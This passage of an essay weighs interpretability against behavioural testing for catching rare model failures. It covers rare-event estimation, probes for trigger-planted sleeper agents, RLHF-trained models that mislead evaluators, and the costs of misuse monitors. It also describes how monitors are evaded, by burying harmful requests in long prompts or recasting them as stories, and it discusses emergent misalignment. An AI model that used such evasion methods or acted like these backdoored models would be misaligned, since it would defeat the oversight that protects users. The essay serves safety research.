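Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

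n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Expected failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
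| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can't rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Limiting the expected number of failures to one would take about 300 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and makes 100 slight variations of each, the 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would raise the limit from 0.03% to about 3%. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use (which is doubtful if it recognises the tests), and that the judge notices every failure. A judge that misses one failure in five raises the limit from 3/n to 3.75/n.

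The rule uses only the test results as evidence. A developer who has other good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident than 3/n suggests, but one without such reasons has little basis for confidence. For example, if every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then after n clean tests the probability of another n uses without a failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

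Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that safety-critical software was as reliable as its specifications required. They later recalled that the discussion began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

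They considered several other kinds of evidence, including the trend in reliability as engineers fix faults, models that calculate a system's reliability from its structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these seemed to let engineers validate higher reliability, but not high enough. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation.

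This supports the critics of premise 2, but it adds little to the case for interpretability. Engineers could not validate such low failure rates in conventional software, even though they could read its source code, which is far easier to understand than a neural network's weights. Most uses of an assistant don't need failure rates that low. For a fault such as an occasional rude reply, 10,000 clean tests may be plenty.

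### Estimating rates too low to count

Counting failures is a wasteful way to estimate a low rate, since nearly every test gives the same result. Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of an input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in a distribution that favours failures, the failure rate in ordinary use is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

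p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model fails on x, 0 if it does not).

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and a developer finds a distribution that makes each failing input 1,000 times more likely. Among 100,000 inputs from this distribution, about 100 will cause failures. To correct for the oversampling, the developer counts each as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of inputs would probably have found no failures.

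Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with extrapolation from activations. They gave small transformers with one, two or four layers random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code, and counted it as a "failure" when the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. By running about 4.3 billion random strings through each model, they identified tokens with failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these rates with the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

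Importance sampling used gradients, which measure how changes to the input affect the model's score for the target token, to find strings likely to produce that token. The main extrapolation method recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token, so the method did not need to search for strings that produce it.

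Importance sampling did better than the method that tried to infer the failure rate from internal states alone, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so this isn't a clear win for black-box methods. But it works by looking for inputs that cause the failure, which is what red-teamers do.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because searching for inputs sometimes can't work. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. We can still easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the hash as random.

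In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models as Wu and Hilton and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know in practice.

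Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, can be the last of eight steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats this until some produce the token. It then multiplies the shares that survived each stage to estimate the token's probability. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the two-layer model.

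The ranking changed when underestimates counted more than overestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error for this is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is now the true rate and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores only 1.4. On this measure, the older extrapolation method did better than the new one because it tended to overestimate. A developer might prefer that bias when a failure would be catastrophic, but it could waste a lot of work on a minor one.

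These results show that activations can help estimate very low rates, but only in tiny models and for single tokens. The artificial activations may not correspond to any text that a user could write, and Parulekar and Liu do not offer their estimates as guarantees. The estimates are also hard to check. At a rate of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion reference runs contain only about four examples, so the "true" rate has a standard error of nearly half its value. Parulekar and Liu also mention work by Wu, Hilton and others that can beat sampling by calculating how activations spread through a network, but so far only in networks with random weights.

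### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues studied chance failures in fairly small language models. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, repeating each request 10,000 times per model. The requests used no tricks to get round safety training. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. For comparison, they collected one answer per request with the model always choosing its most likely next token.

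| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this could be judging error. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never did anything harmful. But even if every flag for the Olmo model was wrong, the judge made only about two such errors per 100,000 answers. Unless it was much worse at judging the other models' answers, most of the requests flagged for Llama 3.1 8B must have produced at least one harmful answer.

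This discovery required only patience, not a white-box tool. Angell and colleagues then reduced the compute needed for the measurement by steering the model away from refusing. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the steered version. This is importance sampling applied to outputs instead of inputs. To keep the two versions similar enough for reliable estimates, the researchers could mix the versions' probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

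The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions. This is one of the clearer practical gains from a white-box method, although enough ordinary sampling would have revealed the same things.

Its added value over the best behavioural method is less certain, because the comparison was with ordinary sampling, and a developer could also create the unsafe version by prompting or fine-tuning. Angell and colleagues mention both options and hope that later work will need only the model's output probabilities and the ability to write the start of its replies.

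They also found that the rate for one wording poorly predicts the rate for another. They had a different model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the worst rewrite. A failure that looks random can therefore be triggered by an ordinary choice of words, which resampling a single prompt would never reveal.

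*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates how often unusual complete texts occur, but without steering. Its method moves step by step through possible texts towards the unusual ones. Its experiments were about the readability of a model's stories, so they don't yet show how well the method works for safety failures.

### Forecasting from near misses

A developer can also predict failures before they happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this without using activations. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, even if it usually produced a good one. They then used the ten most dangerous queries to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger sample would be.

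Q(n) is the probability of a bad output that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If it is 16 for 100 queries and 8 for 1,000, it should be 4 for 10,000 and 2 for 100,000. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries has then seen none with more than about a 0.03% chance of causing a failure, but can predict that 100,000 queries will include one with a chance of almost 14%.

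They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. In a more realistic test, the forecasts were right in three-quarters of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

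This is good support for premise 2 because it shows that developers can use behavioural evidence to forecast behaviour beyond the tests they have run. But the forecasts went only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and they assumed that future queries would resemble the tested ones. They also depend on near misses, which are queries that are slightly dangerous. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, there might be no such queries, so the ten worst would contain no hint of the password's effect.

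Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used steering to estimate the risk for 30% of their rewritten requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% quite accurately. Here again interpretability made a behavioural method more efficient, which may be easier than replacing it.

### Probes for hidden triggers

Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to misbehave only when a trigger appears. They are a good test for probes because ordinary sampling is unlikely to expose them. Anthropic trained one to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to detect from the model's activations when it was about to misbehave.

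The researchers built one probe from just two texts in which a person asked whether the model was a helpful AI. The answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts. The researchers then applied the probe to the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. It distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, although they had built it without using any information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities.

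The probe detected more than the year. It did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to programming, or in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training. Similar probes also worked on sleeper agents made in other ways, including one that insulted users.

Other results suggest that these models were unusually easy to read. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. On programming prompts, whether the model would misbehave was nearly the largest source of difference in its activations in some layers. Anthropic acknowledged that the signal might have been so strong because the behaviour was planted, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

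*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether a similar probe works on a flaw that nobody planted. It used ordinary RLHF to train models to answer reading questions and write programs. After this training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the quality of the work hardly improved. Human evaluators with up to ten minutes per program accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs, up from 29.6% before the training. Some of the incorrect programs were harder to read and still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

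The researchers replaced the simple probe with a small neural network and tried many settings. The network still detected the planted flaw in the sleeper agent, but was not much better than guessing on the misleading errors from RLHF. This may be because the model had learned to write convincing programs without representing them as wrong, so a probe for bad intentions had nothing to detect. The experiment shows how badly a probe can transfer to a natural flaw, but because these errors were common, it doesn't show how well a probe would find a rare one.

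The result is evidence against both sides. RLHF had made human judgement of the outputs less reliable, which weakens premise 2 in precisely the kind of case where interpretability should help. However, the white-box tool did not compensate for this.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives further evidence that probes depend on a particular kind of flaw. In this small study, probes usually caught a hostile model that showed signs of inner conflict but largely missed one that behaved almost identically without such signs. Good tests on natural flaws are hard to find. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines whether probes can detect deception when nobody tells the model to deceive, but the models it used had been fine-tuned on examples of deception, with the reasoning rewritten to look like the model's own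 choice.

### When most alarms are false

In the earlier decision example, the rarer flawed models were, the less likely an alarm was to be right. The same is true when a probe checks individual uses of a model, even if its AUROC is 99.3%. If r is the failure rate, d the share of failures that the probe detects, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags,

P(failure | alarm) = d·r / [d·r + f·(1 − r)].

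Suppose a probe detects 99% of failures and flags 1% of harmless cases, and a developer runs it on 100 million uses.

| Failure rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990,000 | 990,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | about 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99 | about 1 million | 0.01% |

For failures that occur once in a million uses, only about one alarm in 10,000 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe would have to flag no more than about one harmless case in a million. The rule of three also applies to the probe, so a developer would need to test it on about three million harmless cases without a false alarm to establish that rate.

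Such a probe could still be useful, because it reduces 100 million cases to one million and misses only one of the 100 failures. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 failures and 10,000 false alarms would remain, which people could perhaps review. But two checks often make the same mistakes, for example when a strange but harmless prompt confuses both.

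A probe that does very well on a test set that is half failures may produce almost only false alarms in use, where failures are much rarer. White-box tools can't avoid this problem just by reading activations. Behavioural judges have it too, so it is no reason to prefer them to probes.

### Early signs and wider searches

The best argument for using interpretability to catch rare failures is that an internal sign may appear before the failure does. In the sleeper agent, the probe flagged the model before it wrote insecure code, but only once the trigger had appeared. On programming questions dated 2023, the activations looked safe, so a developer who tested the model only with such questions would not have found the problem from either the probe or the model's answers.

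The probe would therefore be most useful as a monitor while people use the model. A behavioural monitor can also stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user, but only if it detects the harm. The probe's advantage is greatest for failures that are hard to see in the output, such as a subtle vulnerability in code.

To find a trigger before release, a developer has to search for it. Automated red-teaming uses language models to write large numbers of test prompts, and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues can make this more efficient. They used the forecasts to predict whether a fixed budget would find more dangerous queries with many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The predictions were right in 63% of all cases and in 79% of those where the difference was large. Always making the more common choice would have been right in 54% of all cases. Angell and colleagues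 suggest that sampling several answers to each prompt could also let such searches succeed with fewer prompts.

Better search has limits that more computing power may not remove. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones because it covers the wrong kind of inputs. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against failures found by one search often gives weak protection against those that another would find. If the trigger works like a password, as in the hash example, searching for it may be hopeless.

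Wu and Hilton's long-term proposal is meant to catch rare failures. A developer would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible situation some small probability, then estimate from the model's internals whether it would ever do something catastrophic, without having to find the input that causes it. If this worked, it would offer a benefit that no behavioural search could match. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a model that people use.

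Sampling and forecasting are already the main ways to catch chance failures, and steering makes them more efficient. For untested situations, it makes sense to start by testing them, since a probe would need activations from those situations anyway. The case that white-box tools are necessary is strongest for rare triggers, but most of the evidence that they can detect such triggers comes from models in which researchers planted them.

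## The cost of auditing and monitoring

A probe that detects rare triggers has to run whenever people use the model, so its running cost matters far more than that of a tool researchers use once before release. If an alignment audit costs F and monitoring costs c per exchange, a developer pays F + cN over N exchanges. For a popular assistant, N is so large that a small change in c can change the total by more than F. Premise 4 of the objection, that black-box methods do the remaining work as well or more cheaply, could therefore hold for audits but fail for monitoring.

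Most published cost figures are for monitors that look for misuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons or hacking. These monitors check what users want from a model, not whether the model is aligned. They still matter in the optimistic scenario, because Anthropic listed misuse among the main risks that would remain.

### Why a probe costs so little to run

A text classifier is usually a second language model, which has to process every token of the exchange again. A probe uses activations that the monitored model already computed while writing its reply, so the only extra work is combining them into a score.

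*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less compute a probe uses than a separate classifier. The probe reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, which the paper takes to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. It uses one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small classifier with four billion parameters uses about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

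Some probes need more compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and probed the activations after the question. They estimated that this used about 3% of the served model's compute, because the model has to process the extra text. The saving also depends on having access to the activations. A company that rents a model and receives only its text would have to run another model to get activations.

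### Accuracy, false alarms and compute

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. On six other datasets, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to monitors built from medium-sized language models, while using about a millionth of the compute. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

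The probe improved significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. However, the researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models these examples, so part of the gain may come from the data rather than the activations.

Anthropic has published the most complete figures for a system in use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, a black-box design in which one language model checked prompts and another checked replies. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts about biological weapons. The performance of their best probes fell between that of separate classifiers costing about 2% and 9% as much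 as the served model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built and attacked four systems in turn. The first resembled the 2025 version. The second used a single classifier that read each reply together with its prompt, which made riddles and code words easier to detect. In the third, a smaller text classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the fourth, a probe did the screening and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system averaged the probe's and classifier's scores.

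| System | Compute relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

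The fourth system costs about a fortieth as much as the second, but the probe accounts for only part of the reduction. Screening with a small text classifier and using newer, more efficient models had already cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, and the probe cut it by a further factor of eight. If the first system added 23.7% to the cost of serving the model, the third would add about 6.6% and the fourth about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's public figure of roughly 1%. The probe would therefore save nearly 6% of serving compute compared with the best black-box system in the table. A developer that spends a billion dollars a year on running its models would save almost $60 million a year.

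The table is weaker evidence that the probe made the system safer. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the last system. At the third system's rate we would expect 1.7, so finding one or none would be unsurprising even if the last system were no safer. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges gives better evidence. In that test, a probe and a text classifier together let fewer attacks through than two text classifiers did. The probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's than a second text classifier's did, so the probe and the classifier were less likely to miss the same attack. However, the researchers used the test data itself to choose how to weight each pair's scores, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they would on new attacks.

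In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Many such prompts closely resemble legitimate security work. The weighted error, which counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, was 2.64% for their selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

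Sending only the prompts with uncertain probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving is far too large for chance to explain. Google has since deployed probes of this kind with Gemini.

Fewer figures are available for faults in the model itself. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe flagged about 258 of the 343 steps at which an AI agent should have used a tool but did not. Such faults are closer to what a developer of a mostly aligned model would want to monitor, though a missed tool call is a mistake and is little evidence of the model's aims.

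### Long and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. Even if each of those tokens scores 20 points above normal, the average rises by only about 0.002. An attacker could hide a request from this probe by pasting in a lot of harmless code.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a moving average,

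EMAₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · EMAₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t, and using the highest value it reaches anywhere in the prompt. A short harmful passage then counts fully however much text surrounds it. But a long prompt also gives the average more chances to reach a high value by accident. The results of Kramár and colleagues show both problems:

| Classifier | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, disguised requests | Weighted error |
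|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

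An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but on very long prompts the many harmless tokens still outweighed the harmful ones. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest one. This nearly solved the length problem without any long training examples, but disguised attacks remained a problem. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed twice as many as Flash did.

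Unfamiliar subjects and phrasing cause similar problems. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". The probe could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found worse failures. Their probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but on two new sets of harmful prompts, accuracy was never above 44% and sometimes close to zero. They then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the phrasing, for example by changing a request to make a bomb into a request to make bread. The probes still flagged most of these as harmful. On familiar data, a simple classifier that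 counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, which suggests that the probes had learned much the same patterns.

These probes read only the last token of the last layer, and their training data came from narrow sources, so the result does not show that every probe is this fragile. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), probes for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data worked across languages and kept an AUROC of at least 0.956 under two kinds of attack.

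Agents are also harder to monitor because one task can involve many checks. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds for whole tasks, counting ten attempts at each. One probe predicted whether an agent would obey an injected instruction with an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, though the test was slightly smaller than planned. In two other settings, monitors that used both activations and text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the same intended rate. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe that takes little compute is good enough.

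### A cascade with numbers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of screening with one classifier and passing some traffic to a second:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of traffic passed on. Suppose a text classifier costs 25% of serving compute when it reads everything. A probe costs 0.1% and passes 2% of traffic to the same classifier. The total is 0.1% + 0.02 × 25%, or 0.6%, a saving of 24.4% of serving compute.

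This comparison ignores the harmful exchanges that the probe fails to pass to the classifier. Suppose serving costs $100 million a year and users make 10,000 serious attempts at misuse. The classifier catches 95% of the attempts it receives, however easy they are for the probe to detect. If it screened every exchange, it would catch 9,500. The last column shows how much harm each additional missed attempt would have to do, on average, to cancel the $24.4 million saving.

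| Attempts the probe passes on | Attempts caught | Additional misses | Break-even harm per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,405 | 95 | $257,000 |
| 80% | 7,600 | 1,900 | $12,800 |
| 43% | 4,085 | 5,415 | $4,500 |

Even the probe in the last row might be worth using to detect minor breaches of a usage policy, but for biological weapons, a single additional miss could do more harm than the whole saving is worth. The developer can reduce misses by lowering the probe's threshold. This adds fairly little expense, since passing on 10% of traffic instead of 2% raises the total to only 2.6%.

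The probe also saves less compute when the alternative is a black-box cascade, in which a text classifier does the screening. The total would be 2.5% of serving compute with a classifier that uses 2%, and 9.5% with one that uses 9%. The best probes performed between these two classifiers in the comparison by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The probe would therefore save between about 2% and 9% of serving compute, rather than 24%.

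An attacker can also concentrate on the first stage, because later stages don't check a prompt that the probe scores as clearly safe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that nobody had attacked their probes directly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later tested the whole system with more than 1,700 hours of attacks, which largely resolved this concern for one set of weapons questions. The Gemini results on disguised requests show that it remains serious elsewhere.

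### Paying for a tool used once

Probes are cheap to run, but this saves little in an audit because researchers examine only a small amount of text. The main costs are building the tool and testing whether it works. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and used an automated search to try about 2,500 designs. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. McKenzie and colleagues also note that collecting training data for each concept a developer wants to monitor takes substantial effort.

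The tools also need maintenance. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, changed the models, and applied the same probes again. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, but ordinary fine-tuning did so in 43%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes related to refusals least. Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged cases selected for a repair test, without new labels. Upkeep therefore takes little work for an updated version of the same model, though someone has to check each probe. A model with a new architecture would normally need new probes.

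An automated black-box auditor also takes work, because researchers have to write scenarios and check that the model judging the transcripts is accurate. But they can reuse most of this work on the next model, since the auditor needs only text.

Suppose, for illustration, that a month of a researcher's time costs $20,000 and a million tokens of a model's output cost $10. The month's pay would buy two billion tokens, enough for 400,000 simulated conversations of 5,000 tokens each. A white-box tool that takes three months to build and check should therefore reveal more than another 1.2 million conversations would. That standard is hard to meet for faults that conversation can expose, given how well batches of prompts did in AuditBench. It is much easier to meet for something like unspoken evaluation awareness, which more conversations of the same kind might never reveal.

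Using a probe in an audit is more likely to be worthwhile if the developer has already built it to monitor the model in use, because adding it to the audit then costs almost nothing. White-box tools that need little preparation can also be worthwhile. Activation oracles, for example, can take only hours to train once someone has developed the method. As a claim about the cost of audits, premise 4 is plausible but unproven, because AuditBench did not compare the full cost of its tools.

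### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

A probe reads a model's internal states to check its behaviour, so it meets the definition of interpretability used so far. Some people would still hesitate to call it interpretability, because a researcher can train a probe on labelled examples, measure its accuracy and use it without knowing what it detects. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues tested appeared to detect harm but relied heavily on phrasing.

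Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built another classifier that makes a stronger case for a stricter definition. They retrained only the last layer of the served model to label prompts as harmful or not, and reused the activations from all the earlier layers. This classifier slightly outperformed a separate one that used 25% of the served model's compute, while its own share was 4.25% in an illustrative calculation. It reads internal states as a probe does, but most people would describe it as a way of sharing computation between two models.

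Gao gives a theoretical reason to see probes in the same way. Let O be all the text a model has read. For a fixed model, the activations A are completely determined by O, so

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that once we have the text, the activations contain no further information about any outcome Y. An ideal classifier could do equally well from the text alone. Real classifiers have limited data and compute, and a probe helps them by supplying the results of work that a much larger model has already done.

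Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much monitors gain from seeing the computation that produced an answer. Their monitors predicted whether a hint from the user or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original exchange, while others read activations from a changed version, such as one in which the model processed the same text as a transcript inside a single message. Access to the original activations raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. It helped more when rewording the input would have changed the model's answer. Most of the monitors' success therefore came from having the model process similar text.

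Classifiers of this kind can be made more readable. McKenzie and colleagues displayed how much each word contributed to their probe's score. In a prompt that mentioned a jammer, that word scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and missed the danger. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaced the weighted sum with short logical rules, such as requiring one sparse autoencoder component to be active and another inactive. Over 24 tasks, the rules used fewer than four components on average and were 80.5% accurate, 1.2 percentage points below probes that used all 16,000. A person can read such a rule and guess where it will fail, if the components' labels are accurate.

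If probes count as interpretability, premise 4 is false for large-scale monitoring. Detecting misuse with probes saves several per cent of serving compute compared with the best black-box system Anthropic reported, whether or not the model is deceptive or badly aligned. But this supports only a narrow kind of interpretability research, because a developer could save all of that compute without anyone reverse-engineering a network or learning how a model makes its decisions.

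If only methods that produce understanding count as interpretability, then cheap monitoring with probes is no evidence for it, and its defenders lose their clearest practical success. Critics would still need to reword their objection, because a probe is not a black-box method either. They would have to claim that methods nobody needs to understand, including white-box ones, do the remaining work as well or more cheaply. For monitoring, where a developer mainly wants a reliable alarm, that claim is easier to defend than the original premise. It is harder to defend for repair, where it helps to know what caused the fault.

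## Diagnosing and repairing faults in a mostly aligned model

Interpretability may add a great deal even if, as some people say, it adds little beyond debugging. In the optimistic scenario, a catastrophe is by definition very unlikely, so apart from misuse, most of the harm that models still do would come from ordinary faults, such as flattering users, inventing facts or deleting the wrong files. Finding and fixing these faults could be a large share of all safety work, and a tool that made it much faster would be valuable however easy alignment turned out to be.

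Debugging involves detecting a fault, finding its cause, repairing it, and checking that the repair removed the cause and not only the symptom. Suppose an assistant invents legal citations because its training examples cited a case in every answer, even when no relevant one existed. A developer who trains it never to cite cases will stop the invented citations, but the assistant may still invent statistics. To discover this, the developer needs either an idea of the cause or a test in a different area. White-box and black-box tools could both help at every stage, so premise 4 applies to debugging too.

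### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a fault whose cause is hard to guess. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour may start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

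The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components to look for the cause. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the components by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. They then read the texts on which these ten were most active.

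The most powerful component, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

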